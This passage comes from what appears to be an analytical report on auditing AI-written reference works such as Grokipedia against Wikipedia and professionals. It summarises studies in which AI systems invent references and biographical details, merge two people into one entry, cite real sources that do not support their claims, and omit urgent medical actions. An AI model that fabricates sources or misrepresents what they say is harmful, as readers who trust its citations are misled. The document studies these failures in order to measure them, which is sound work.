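In 2005 the news staff of the journal Nature compared Wikipedia with Encyclopaedia Britannica. They sent experts 50 pairs of entries on scientific subjects, one from each encyclopedia, without revealing which was which, and got 42 usable reviews. According to The Signpost's *Nature study* (2005), the reviewers found 162 errors in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or 3.9 and 2.9 per article. These totals included omissions and misleading statements as well as false ones. The reviewers also found four serious errors in each encyclopedia, such as misunderstandings of important concepts.

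Journalists could thus report either that Wikipedia had a third more errors or that the two encyclopedias were equally prone to serious ones. If a serious error counts 25 points and every other error counts one, Wikipedia scores 262 and Britannica 223, a gap of 17 percent. But four serious errors each is very weak evidence that their rates of serious error are equal. By a standard calculation, an even split of eight errors is consistent with either encyclopedia having about five times the other's rate.

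Encyclopaedia Britannica published a long rebuttal in 2006, after media organisations around the world reported that Wikipedia was almost as accurate. The company argued that dozens of the encyclopedia's supposed inaccuracies were not inaccuracies, and that some of the texts the reviewers read did not come from it. Nature (2006) rejected the charges, which it summarised as "misrepresentation, sloppiness and indifference to scholarly standards", and maintained that the comparison was fair.

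Blinding addresses part of Britannica's complaint. Reviewers who didn't know the source had no reason to invent more faults in one encyclopedia than in the other, so their mistakes should have inflated both totals. Blinding doesn't help if reviewers are given the wrong text. Also, only one expert read each pair of articles, so nobody could measure how often two experts would agree. An auditor can avoid both problems by using two graders and confirming that they see the same text a reader would.

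For a more recent human baseline, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, looked for places where the English Wikipedia contradicts itself. They drew 700 single facts at random from its articles and used a system built on a language model to search the rest of the encyclopedia for conflicting statements. The system flagged 44 of the facts, and people confirmed contradictions for 23, or 3.3 percent of the sample, with a margin of 1.7 points at 99 percent confidence. Extrapolating to the whole encyclopedia gives an estimate of at least 37.6 million contradicted facts.

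The figure isn't an error rate, because when two statements conflict, the one in the sample may be the correct one. On the other hand, the system probably missed some contradictions, and it can't detect a false statement that nothing else in Wikipedia contradicts.

Most of the contradictions would probably rank as minor on a severity scale. In a separate collection of 331 contradictions, mostly drawn from important articles, Semnani and colleagues found that 54.7 percent were numerical. Of those, 42 percent were off by one, often in the year of a historical event. Others were larger. One table dates the creation of a French dukedom 23 years too early, to the year the first duke was born.

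Semnani and colleagues also asked eight experienced Wikipedia editors to look for contradictions in articles known to contain several. The editors found 64.7 percent more per hour with the system than with their usual search engines and chatbots. An auditor who gives checkers such a tool for only the AI work or only the human work would therefore make that work look worse by comparison than it is.

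### Omissions in medical advice

An answer can contain nothing false and still harm a patient by leaving out an urgent test. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark that counts this kind of error. They took questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care and altered details to hide the patients' identities. The benchmark has 100 cases in ten specialties, with ten variants of each.

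For each case, the researchers listed actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a particular test or prescribing a particular drug, for a total of 4,249 across all cases. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated every action separately on a nine-point scale that covered both the harm of taking a wrong action and the harm of leaving out a right one. The three ratings fell within a three-point range for 95.5 percent of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians had rated it severe. Otherwise, it dropped to a lower class.

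Depending on the AI system, between 2.9 and 24.6 percent of cases contained a potentially severe error, and more than 80 percent of these errors were omissions. Tools that search medical literature before answering did best. Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical adviser that recommends nothing. It would have no errors if only false statements were counted, but it had the potential for severe harm in 37 percent of cases, a higher rate than any of the AI systems had.

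Their main score combines *precision*, the share of recommended actions that were right, with *recall*, the share of necessary actions that the system recommended. Both give more weight to severe errors. The combination is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A system with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5 gets an F1 score of 0.64, below the simple average of 0.70, so high precision can't make up for what the system leaves out. Nearly all the models had lower recall than precision.

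For a human comparison, 101 US generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases. They used conventional resources for two, had access to GPT-5.4 for two and could use anything for the other two. Access to AI improved their scores, but the physicians who used it still scored lower than many AI systems alone. They often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them.

This is good evidence that the best systems can outperform a generalist at answering such questions in writing. But the doctors in the original cases were asking specialists, so a hospital that wanted to replace its specialist advice service would have to compare the AI with them. The automated grader also often marked an omission when a plan implied an action without stating it, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up that a doctor might take for granted. Some of the errors are therefore less alarming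 than they sound, although Wu and colleagues' requirement that a "severe" rating be unanimous reduces the number of errors counted as severe.

*IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm of medical omissions separately from other errors, on a scale from 0 to 4. In one of its cases, GPT-5.2 received the maximum of 4, while four of the five other models received 1. Most of the scores come from a single answer per model, so one case is weak evidence of which model is safer.

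### How bad the failures are

Many comparisons of AI with professionals record only which piece of work was better. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's researchers collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, based on real work by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by the AI and the professional, taking more than an hour per comparison on average. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the professional 47.6 percent of the time.

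The comparisons were not perfectly blind, since Grok sometimes referred to itself by name and OpenAI's models used many dashes. Two experts who judged the same comparison agreed 71 percent of the time. The scores are from autumn 2025, and current models are much stronger, as the Remote Labor Index results show.

In a win rate, a loss over untidy formatting counts the same as a loss over a dangerous mistake. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore asked additional experts to grade the cases that GPT-5 lost.

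| Rating of GPT-5's losing work | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| Acceptable, but worse than the professional's | About 48% |
| Bad and unfit for use | About 26% |
| Catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud | About 3% |
| Actually better than the professional's | About 23% |

Nearly half of the losing work was usable, so GPT-5 looks better than its win rate suggests. But it won 39 percent of its comparisons, so it lost at most 61 percent, and 3 percent of those losses were catastrophic. That is at most nearly one catastrophic result in 50 tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues put the average cost of a professional's work on a task at $361, while GPT-5's cost less than a dollar. If a company used the output without checking it, the saving of about $360 per task would disappear once the average catastrophe cost more than about $20,000. Most disasters in some kinds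 of work, such as writing social media posts, would cost much less than that, but a wrong diagnosis could easily cost more.

Nobody graded the professionals' errors by severity. The professionals might also produce a catastrophic result once in 50 tasks, or once in 5,000, and the case for replacing them depends heavily on that rate.

The same gap affects the largest study of AI answers about news, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC. In May and June 2025, broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Then 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. For accuracy, they marked "some issues" if the mistakes would not materially mislead a reader and "significant issues" if they could.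 They also graded how answers used sources, separated fact from opinion, gave context and handled the broadcasters' own reporting.

Forty-five percent of answers had significant issues, and 81 percent had issues of some kind. Poor sourcing was the most common significant issue, at 31 percent, compared with 20 percent for accuracy, including the accuracy of quotations. Gemini had significant issues in 76 percent of its answers, about twice the rate of any other assistant. Yet it had the lowest rate of significant issues on the separate question of factual accuracy.

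| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant issue with factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 18% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 16% |
| Gemini | 76% | 14% |

Gemini's overall result came mainly from its sourcing, and it also did worst on quotations. Sourcing matters a lot to a reader who wants to check an answer, but whether the answer is true matters more to one who will read it without checking.

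The journalists graded only AI answers, so we can't conclude from the 45 percent figure that the assistants were worse than a newsroom. A broadcaster's own articles would presumably have far fewer significant issues, but some would lack context or blur fact and opinion. The broadcasters also compete with AI assistants for readers and want governments to regulate them. But project teams rechecked every significant issue for evidence, which should have removed the weakest complaints.

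The study partly repeated earlier BBC research. On the BBC's questions, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51 to 37 percent between the two rounds. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 45 percent figure in July 2026, though that figure came from free assistants that were by then more than a year old.

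### Why a merged identity is worse than many slips

Grokipedia's two articles about Adair show how a weighted score can go wrong. He found 32 errors in the article about his career as a journalist, including seven details that Grok seemed to have made up, such as an award from Manhattan College. The other article, which merges him with the baseball player, had so many errors that he couldn't count them. In it, he manages the Chicago White Sox in 1970, then creates the fact-checking site PolitiFact and wins a Pulitzer Prize.

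If the seven invented details are major errors and the other 25 are minor, the journalist article gets 60 penalty points with MQM's weights. If the grader records the merger as a single critical error, the baseball article gets 25 and looks better. Counting every false sentence separately would probably reverse the ranking, but the score would then depend on the article's length. The rule that any critical error fails the entry gives the right result without counting errors.

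The merger should be graded as critical because a reader can't correct for it. Someone who learns that the Manhattan College award never happened can ignore that sentence and still use most of the article. Many sentences in the merged article are true of one man or the other, but the reader can't tell which. An automated check of single facts might pass them, since reliable sources confirm that a Bill Adair played minor league baseball and that a Bill Adair founded PolitiFact. The result is mostly funny in Adair's case, but it would have been serious if his namesake had been a convicted fraudster.

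Misleading emphasis, like merging people, can spoil an article whose individual facts are mostly right. In *Grokipedia's Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)*, Savage (2026) found the basic details in the entry on himself accurate but called the article "full of disinformation", which he attributed to Grok straining to present a conservative viewpoint. Severity classes should therefore cover misleading emphasis as well as false statements.

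Both men were writing about themselves, so they weren't grading blind and they cared how they came across. Their articles still help decide which classes of error an audit needs.

### Errors that recur across a collection

Two reference works can have the same number of errors in every class and still differ in how the errors are distributed. Human contributors make different mistakes, so their errors tend to be scattered. If one model writes every entry, the errors can be correlated, because a single flaw can recur wherever the same situation arises, as a mistake in one of Lsjbot's templates did.

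Suppose the model that produced the hypothetical AI work sometimes reads the symbol for micrograms as milligrams, which makes a dose a thousand times too large. Every drug entry that depends on the symbol could give a lethal dose. In the human work, a pharmacist who made the same mistake would affect only the entries they wrote.

Correlation also makes it less useful to check one entry against another. If two entries each have a chance *p* of getting a fact wrong, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then

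Chance that both are wrong = p² + ρ·p·(1 − p)

If *p* is 2 percent and the errors are uncorrelated, both entries are wrong 0.04 percent of the time, or once in 2,500. If the correlation is 0.5, both are wrong about 1 percent of the time, or 25 times as often. If the correlation is 1, the second entry adds no protection.

A search for contradictions, like the one Semnani and colleagues ran on Wikipedia, can catch scattered mistakes because other articles contradict them, but it can miss an error that is repeated consistently. If a model gives the same wrong date in twenty articles, the search finds no contradiction, so an AI-written encyclopedia could do better than Wikipedia on this test while being less accurate.

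The same problem arises when one AI system checks another. Wu and colleagues had models review and revise each other's medical advice. Teams that combined models from different companies did better than models that reviewed their own provider's work, which suggests that the companies' models make partly different errors. The gains also depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer. An auditor who uses a model to help with grading should therefore choose a strong one that comes from a different company than the model that wrote the entries.

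Human errors can also be correlated, because contributors copy from the same outdated textbook or from each other, and an editor's wrong belief can affect a whole subject. A shared flaw is easier to repair than scattered ones, since a publisher that discovers the microgram problem can find and correct every affected entry at once.

W3C describes an option in MQM to count an error less when it recurs in the same form. This makes sense for a translator who has got one term wrong throughout a manual and can fix it with a single search, but less so for the drug entries, because each wrong dose could poison a different reader. The auditor should report both the number of affected entries and the number of separate causes.

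When the experts find a critical error, they should also try to work out what caused it and search the whole collection for other entries with the same flaw. The auditor should list these entries separately and leave them out of the error rate, because they are not a random sample.

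## Checking where the content comes from

An auditor can find the cause of an error much faster if the entry records where each statement came from. This record, the entry's provenance, also helps readers who have no expert to ask. Someone who doubts a drug dose can check it against the cited source.

The auditor draws a random sample of single statements and asks four questions about each. Does the cited source exist? Does it say what the entry claims? Is it reliable? Is it independent of the human work the AI would replace? This order saves effort because the auditor doesn't have to assess the reliability of a source that doesn't exist. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, warns that a displayed citation often shows only that a source exists, and sometimes doesn't show even that much.

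The *support rate* is the share of statements whose cited source exists and says what the entry claims. The auditor should calculate it both over all statements and over cited statements only:

Support rate over all statements = supported statements ÷ all statements

Support rate over cited statements = supported statements ÷ cited statements

In the invented case, suppose the auditor checks 400 statements from each work.

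| | AI work | Human work |
|---|---|---|
| Statements checked | 400 | 400 |
| Cited | 360 | 320 |
| Supported | 300 | 288 |
| Support rate over all statements | 75% | 72% |
| Support rate over cited statements | 83% | 90% |

The AI work scores slightly higher when all statements are counted, because it cites sources for more of them. But one in six of its citations fails to support the statement, compared with one in ten for the human work. A bad citation is arguably worse than none, because readers can see when a citation is missing and know that the statement may be unchecked.

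A publisher could inflate the rate over cited statements by deleting the weakest citations, and the rate over all statements by adding citations for facts that nobody doubts. The three-point gap over all statements could be sampling error, since the margin of error is about six points. The gap over cited statements is probably real, since it is almost seven points and the margin is about five. Both margins would be wider if many of the statements came from the same few entries.

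The auditor also has to decide when a statement counts as cited. An article's introduction may summarise statements that are cited further down. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) therefore checked nearly 50,000 claims in the introductions of 1,500 Wikipedia biographies against the body of the article, and about 100,000 claims in the body against their cited sources. The evidence for a claim often had several parts, so a checker who looks for one matching sentence will miss some support.

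### Whether the source exists

Language models sometimes invent references with plausible titles and authors. Scholarly papers are a good place to look for these, because databases list most real papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives. They searched for each title in two large databases, then looked up most of the titles they hadn't found on Google Scholar. Some real references still had no match, for instance because of garbled formatting, so Zhao and colleagues used as a baseline the share that went unmatched before language models were widely used, and counted only the excess.

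By August 2025, the excess was 0.21 percent of references on bioRxiv, 0.27 percent in PubMed Central (published biomedical papers), 0.39 percent on arXiv and 1.91 percent on SSRN. If the trend continued to December, the four archives gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. The invented references were spread thinly across many papers, which suggests that authors accepted a model's suggestions without checking them all.

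Human review caught few of the invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79 percent of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to publication, and 85 percent of the invented references remained in the journal versions. An auditor can't assume that every reference in the human work is real, especially if its contributors now use AI.

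Experts in language technology make the same mistake. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found that nearly 300 papers from three leading conferences in the field in 2024 and 2025 contained at least one invented reference. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference.

The size of the problem depends heavily on how researchers count it. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a study in The Lancet that found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues' papers from PubMed Central had about 51 references each, so their rate of 0.27 percent implies roughly one invented reference for every seven papers. Even allowing for papers with several invented references, that is dozens of times the Lancet figure for 2025. The Lancet study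 counted references it had identified as fabricated, and probably missed many. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues would be too high if something other than language models had also made references harder to match, but both studies found a steep rise.

A failed search doesn't prove that a source is invented. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects its own first version, which reported that 17 percent of the citations in 50 survey papers couldn't be traced. The revised version no longer treats an unanswered database query as evidence that a work doesn't exist. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education research, started with 464 suspicious references, but manual checks confirmed only 30 as invented. Even so, confirmed cases rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026 at the one conference with complete data for both years.

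The auditor should have a person search for each source that a program can't find. Real web pages disappear, so checking a link also means searching the Internet Archive, which stores old copies of web pages. If it has a copy, the source probably existed when the entry cited it.

### Whether the source supports the statement

Wiki Education, an organisation that trains new Wikipedia editors, expected invented sources to be the main problem in AI-written articles. It ran an AI detector on 3,078 articles that its participants had created since 2022, and the detector flagged 178. About half of its staff then spent a month checking the flagged articles. According to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026), only 7 percent had fake sources, but more than two-thirds failed verification because they cited real, relevant sources for plausible claims that didn't appear in them.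 In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed.

Newcomers wrote these articles, some of them using chatbots that are now several years old, so the rates don't describe a current system that looks up sources as it writes. But 93 percent of the articles would have passed a check that their sources existed. As in LLMpedia, a statement that fails verification may still be true.

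Wiki Education's later post *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) explains that when the detector flags participants' text, the organization now asks them to quote the passage that supports each claim. An auditor can require the same of checkers. Quoting the passage takes longer than answering yes or no, but it stops checkers from accepting a source because its title sounds right.

If each statement has one source, the support rate over cited statements is the product of two shares:

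Support rate over cited statements = share of sources that exist × share of existing sources that support the statement

Some tests measure only whether a source supports the statement it is cited for. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that commercial models and research agents fabricated 3 to 13 percent of the web addresses they cited. If 10 percent of a system's sources don't exist and 90 percent of the rest support their statements, its support rate is 81 percent, but a test that leaves out the nonexistent sources would put it at 90 percent.

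The best-known test of whether cited sources support medical answers is SourceCheckup, which Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. The researchers asked seven language models 800 common medical questions and requested sources. Their program split each answer into single statements, downloaded the cited pages and had a language model judge whether any of them supported each statement. Depending on the model, 50 to 90 percent of answers contained at least one statement the sources didn't support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers were not fully supported.

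Those two figures suggest that the failures cluster. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), an earlier version of the research, a doctor checked a sample with four to five statements per answer. If the later answers were about as long and 30 percent of statements failed independently, around four in five answers would include a failure. GPT-4o probably gave some answers with hardly any support and many with full support. An auditor should therefore record which entry each failure came from, since failures confined to a few entries are easier to withdraw than failures scattered through the whole work.

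Newer systems do better at finding real, relevant pages than at reporting what those pages say. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models that search the web and write reports with citations. Among the strongest, more than 94 percent of links worked and more than 80 percent of the linked pages were relevant, but factual accuracy ranged from 39 to 77 percent. Deeper searching lowered accuracy and left the other two measures about the same, perhaps because the models had more material to mix up.

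*OpenBioRQ* (2026) found a similar gap in biomedical research. The model DeepSeek-V4 cited 3,342 papers that existed. An AI judge rated 41 percent of those citations as supporting the claim, 46 percent as partly supporting it and 13 percent as pointing to the wrong paper. The judge read only titles and abstracts, so the full text may fully support some of the claims it marked as partly supported.

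#### How much depends on the grader

Researchers increasingly use AI to check citations because people would take too long to read thousands of sources. In the earlier SourceCheckup study, the AI grader agreed with the consensus of three doctors 88 percent of the time, higher than the average agreement between two of the doctors.

Graders can also differ widely. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), two automatic checkers examined the same 2,000 claims by Reddit Answers, an AI search tool for the discussion site Reddit. One marked 28.8 percent of the claims as unsupported and the other marked 11.0 percent. Both flagged the same 8.7 percent, and at least one flagged 31.1 percent. Both found the highest rate of unsupported claims in finance, so comparisons between subjects were more reliable than the rates themselves.

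In the invented case, changing the grader could easily change the scores by more than the gap between 83 and 90 percent. The auditor should use the same grader for both works, have people recheck a sample of its verdicts, and name the grader in the results.

Some citation errors can be found without an expert. PolitiFact looked at Grokipedia's citations in November 2025, and Tuquero reports that the article on the Canadian singer Feist cited a Vice article for the statement that her father died in May 2021. Vice published that article, a ranking of indie rock songs, in 2017. A program could catch errors like this by comparing dates.

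### Whether the source is reliable

An entry can match its source exactly and still be wrong if the source is wrong. Nobody can investigate every source in a large work, so researchers usually rely on lists that rate websites.

Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) used two such lists in *What did Elon change?* to compare Grokipedia with Wikipedia. In the days after Grokipedia's launch, they downloaded 883,858 of its articles, or 99.8 percent of the site, and matched them by title with articles on the English Wikipedia. One list was Wikipedia's own, in which its editors rate 880 websites they have often argued about. The other was a set of scores from 0 to 1 that Hause Lin and colleagues compiled from several expert ratings of news sites.

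| Share of all citations | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| "Generally reliable" on Wikipedia's list | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| "Generally unreliable" on Wikipedia's list | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| "Blacklisted" on Wikipedia's list | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Score of 0.6 or more from Lin and colleagues | 27.4% | 21.3% |
| Score of 0.2 or less from Lin and colleagues | About 0.01% | 0.03% |

Wikipedia's list isn't a neutral test of which encyclopedia has better sources. Wikipedia's editors wrote it and discourage each other from citing the sites they rate badly, so Wikipedia should score well on it. Musk could also object that the list contains the bias he set out to correct. The scores from Lin and colleagues are a fairer test. Grokipedia's share of higher-quality sources is 22 percent lower than Wikipedia's by those scores, compared with 39 percent lower by Wikipedia's list. Part of the 39 percent gap may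 therefore reflect Wikipedia's preferences, but Wikipedia has the higher share by both measures.

Neither list rates most of the citations, and both rate whole websites, which can publish good and bad pages. Triedman also works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, the business that sells access to Wikipedia's data, although he says the research was independent.

Grokipedia cited more "generally reliable" sources in total than Wikipedia, despite the lower share, because it had almost twice as many citations on the same subjects. Grok seems to have added many weak sources to a reasonable number of good ones. In a preview of the results for Indicator, a publication about online deception, Mantzarlis counted 2.6 million citations to sites that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable, blacklisted or deprecated.

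It is sometimes right to cite an unreliable source, as when an article about a conspiracy theory cites the conspiracy website InfoWars to show what it published. But Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia's article on the "Clinton body count" theory did this without telling readers how unreliable the site is. They also found 1,050 links in Grokipedia to conversations with the Grok chatbot. The article on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt cited a conversation in which a user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him.

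A reliable source may also be unsuitable for a particular claim. A good trial in adults doesn't establish a safe dose for children, and a medical guideline can be out of date. Website ratings can't detect either problem, so someone who knows the subject should read the sources behind any statement that could cause serious harm.

### Why a count of citations misleads

Whether a higher citation count means an AI work is better sourced depends on which articles are compared and whether the count is adjusted for length. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia cited about twice as many sources per article as Wikipedia across the whole site, but its articles were also much longer. Among those without a Wikipedia licence notice, the median article was about 4.6 times as long as its Wikipedia counterpart, judging by its outline.

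Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025), in *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, measured references relative to article length in 17,790 pairs of articles on the subjects that Wikipedia's editors had revised most. Grokipedia's articles were longer, averaging 7,662 words to Wikipedia's 6,281, but had 20.8 references per thousand words to Wikipedia's 35.0. Grokipedia's readers could therefore check less of each article against a cited source.

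On the most heavily revised subjects, Grokipedia has fewer citations even without the adjustment. Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2026), in *Epistemic Substitution*, collected 1,000 pairs of such articles in September 2026. Grokipedia averaged 257.5 citations per article and Wikipedia 336.7. This is consistent with the site-wide figure, since a typical Wikipedia article has far fewer references, a number Grokipedia can easily exceed. Counting rules may also contribute to the difference, because Mehdizadeh and colleagues split Wikipedia's footnotes into separate sources and included books that have no web link.

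Grokipedia's citations also increase almost in proportion to its text, at about 21 per thousand words. Mehdizadeh and colleagues write that this is consistent with a mechanical quota, though they can't see how the system chooses sources. If there is a quota, Grokipedia's citation count adds little information beyond its word count. Wikipedia's citation density varies about three times as much between articles, perhaps because its editors demand more sources for disputed claims and for biographies of living people.

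A count also treats all types of sources alike. Mehdizadeh and colleagues sorted nearly 600,000 citations into eight types, then repeated the comparison on 200 subjects that Wikipedia's editors listed as especially important. The main differences were as follows.

| | Most revised: Wikipedia | Most revised: Grokipedia | Important: Wikipedia | Important: Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic works | 26.7% | 9.9% | 61.8% | 35.8% |
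| News reports | 43.5% | 30.9% | 11.4% | 8.9% |
| Charities and think tanks | 4.3% | 11.8% | 4.0% | 11.7% |
| Posts by private individuals | 1.4% | 6.6% | 0.8% | 3.9% |
| Citations per 1,000 words | 34.0 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 20.5 |

The repeat makes it less likely that the results come from choosing controversial pages. The gap in citation density is much smaller on the important subjects, but Wikipedia still has a far larger share of academic sources.

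Triedman and Mantzarlis seemed to find the opposite, with academic sites making up 19 of Grokipedia's 100 most-cited websites and only 2 of Wikipedia's. But Wikipedia often links to scholarly books through Google Books or the Internet Archive. Counting by website leaves these books out of the academic total, whereas Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified the books themselves.

The study's method has weaknesses too. A language model sorted the sources into categories, and a second model's labels matched on 82 percent of a test sample. Where the labels differed, human coders agreed with each other only 30 percent of the time, so the boundaries between some categories are probably unclear. The categories also don't rank sources by accuracy, because a think tank's report can be more accurate than a journal article. The study also didn't check whether any source supported the statement it was cited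 for. It shows that the two encyclopedias rely on different kinds of authority, but an auditor would still have to calculate how often each one's sources support its statements.

### Whether the content is independent

An AI work can cite real, reliable sources that support its statements and still depend on the human work it is meant to replace. In the invented case, 120 of the AI work's 300 supported statements trace back to the human work. Some entries cite it directly, some cite websites that copied it, and others adapt its statements along with their footnotes. That leaves 180 of the 400 statements, or 45 percent, with independent support. Depending on the human work doesn't make the 120 statements less accurate, but it does make them weaker evidence that the AI work could replace it.

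Citations alone may not reveal this dependence. In Grokipedia's launch version, 56 percent of articles carried a notice that they adapted Wikipedia's text under its licence. Yet Triedman and Mantzarlis found that only 445 citations, about one in every 100,000, were to Wikipedia and its sister sites. So they had to compare the texts, scoring how close short passages were in meaning. Articles with the notice averaged 90 percent similarity to their Wikipedia counterparts, and the others 77 percent. Like Law's similarity scores, these can't measure how much of the text Grok copied.

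Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying. Grokipedia's article on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India had no licence notice, but it included the error "Commissioned on 1996", which also appears on Wikipedia. Two writers may report the same year, but they are unlikely to make the same grammatical error. An auditor can search the AI work for unusual mistakes found in the human work, and should check that the mistakes did not come from a source that both used.

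Copying an article can also remove its sources. Tuquero found that Grokipedia's article on Monday closely matched Wikipedia's but omitted all 22 of Wikipedia's references. The facts may be just as accurate, but the article's support rate is zero.

An AI-written work can also cite itself. In September 2026, Mehdizadeh and colleagues found 269 citations to Grokipedia in 29 of the 1,000 Grokipedia articles they examined. Links to Grok conversations have the same problem, because the model that writes the encyclopedia also wrote the source. If Grok makes a mistake in a chat and an article cites it, the citation seems to confirm the mistake but adds no evidence. The auditor should trace these citations back to a source outside the system and count the statement as unsupported if there isn't one.

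### What an edit history adds

A citation shows where a statement is supposed to come from. On Wikipedia, a reader can also use the edit history to find out when a sentence first appeared, which account added it, how it was worded before and whether anyone objected.

Comparing dates can reveal circular sources that the citations alone would not. Suppose an encyclopedia entry says that a bridge opened in 1931 and cites a 2024 newspaper article. If the entry's edit history shows that the sentence was already there in 2019 without a source, the newspaper may have copied it from the encyclopedia.

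Yasseri and Mohammadi argue that open histories also make bias easier to correct, because readers can see the disputes behind an article. Grokipedia's readers mainly see the finished text. According to Triedman and Mantzarlis, its licensed articles had a log of Grok's changes to Wikipedia's text at launch, but the others had none. The articles Grok had rewritten most were therefore the hardest to trace.

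An edit history doesn't make an entry true, and few readers consult one. Many of Wikipedia's contributors are anonymous. An AI publisher could keep a better record than any human institution does by saving the exact passage the model retrieved for each statement, the date of the search and the version of the model. It would have to save these while the model was writing, because the model's later explanation of why it wrote a sentence may sound convincing but be wrong.

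Corrections belong in the record too. PolitiFact had wrongly reported in an article that Grokipedia made an error about the order of the Nobel Prize ceremony. On December 5, 2025, it removed the claim and added a note explaining the change, so anyone who had relied on the earlier version could learn of the mistake.

### Replacing a work that the system depends on

Grokipedia drew on Wikipedia for its choice of subjects as well as its text. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of Grokipedia's launch entries could be traced to Wikipedia pages with the same title. Wikipedia pages with more readers were more likely to be included. Grokipedia launched with about 12 percent as many articles as the English Wikipedia, but Triedman and Mantzarlis calculated that the matching Wikipedia pages received 69 percent of that site's views. In effect, Wikipedia's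 volunteers and readers had already worked out which subjects people wanted. Hadad and colleagues also found that Grok was more likely to rewrite pages with many references, which suggests that it built on the pages where volunteers had done the most research.

Wikipedia's licence allows this reuse, and human reference works also build on earlier ones. The reuse is a problem only if the AI work is supposed to replace its source. If Wikipedia closed, its existing text would remain available, but its editors would no longer add or correct articles for Grok to adapt.

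An auditor can test how much this would matter. In the invented case, the publisher could block the human work and known copies of it, then have the AI find new sources for the 120 dependent statements. The support rate would stay at 75 percent if the AI found good sources for all of them and fall to 45 percent if it found none. The model may still have learned content from the human work during training, so the test should include events from after training ended. Passing this test would make a much stronger case that the system can replace the human work.

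A successful AI work could also weaken its source by drawing away readers who might have become contributors or donors. Early evidence on Grokipedia suggests the opposite. Mehdizadeh and colleagues cite research by Leung and Strumpf on 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies. After Grokipedia's launch, biographies with a Grokipedia counterpart gained more page views and human edits, and the increase in editing was larger where the two versions differed more. Perhaps the new site drew attention to these pages or gave editors something to respond to. But Grokipedia had few readers compared with Wikipedia, so this result doesn't show what would happen if an AI encyclopedia took most of Wikipedia's audience.

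## Measuring review, correction and updating

An AI encyclopedia that replaced Wikipedia would also have to take over the work of keeping old articles correct. Every entry creates some of this work after publication, and a publisher that adds entries faster than it can look after them builds up a backlog. Each year,

Backlog growth = entries × share that newly need a change − corrections the publisher can make

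In the invented case, suppose that 5 percent of the entries in both works need a change each year.

| | AI work | Human work |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 900,000 | 200,000 |
| Changes needed each year | 45,000 | 10,000 |
| Corrections the publisher can make | 30,000 | 12,000 |
| Backlog after three years | 45,000 | None |

The AI publisher can make two and a half times as many corrections as the human one, but it still falls behind by 15,000 a year. Dividing each publisher's capacity by 5 percent gives the most entries it can keep up to date, which is 600,000 for the AI publisher and 240,000 for the human one. If the AI publisher added 100,000 entries at the end of each year, its backlog after three years would be 60,000 corrections instead of 45,000.

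The equation slightly overstates the backlog, because an entry that goes out of date twice before anyone corrects it needs only one correction. Accounting for this lowers the estimate from 45,000 to about 43,000. The equation also assumes that the backlog starts empty, which is a more serious omission. The AI work already has about 166,000 entries with a critical error, and correcting those alone would take the publisher's whole capacity for five and a half years.

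How much a backlog affects readers depends on which entries the publisher corrects first. The 500,000 entries that people read need 25,000 corrections a year. If the publisher makes those first, it can make only 5,000 of the 20,000 corrections that the unread entries need, and the whole backlog is in entries that nobody has opened. But popular entries probably need correcting more often, since many are about living people and current events. If 20 percent of the 50,000 most-read entries needed a correction each year, the entries that people read would need 32,500 corrections, which is more than the 30,000 the publisher can make.

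### How to test maintenance from outside

A publisher may not know how many corrections it can handle, and an outsider almost never does, so an auditor has to track what happens to entries over time.

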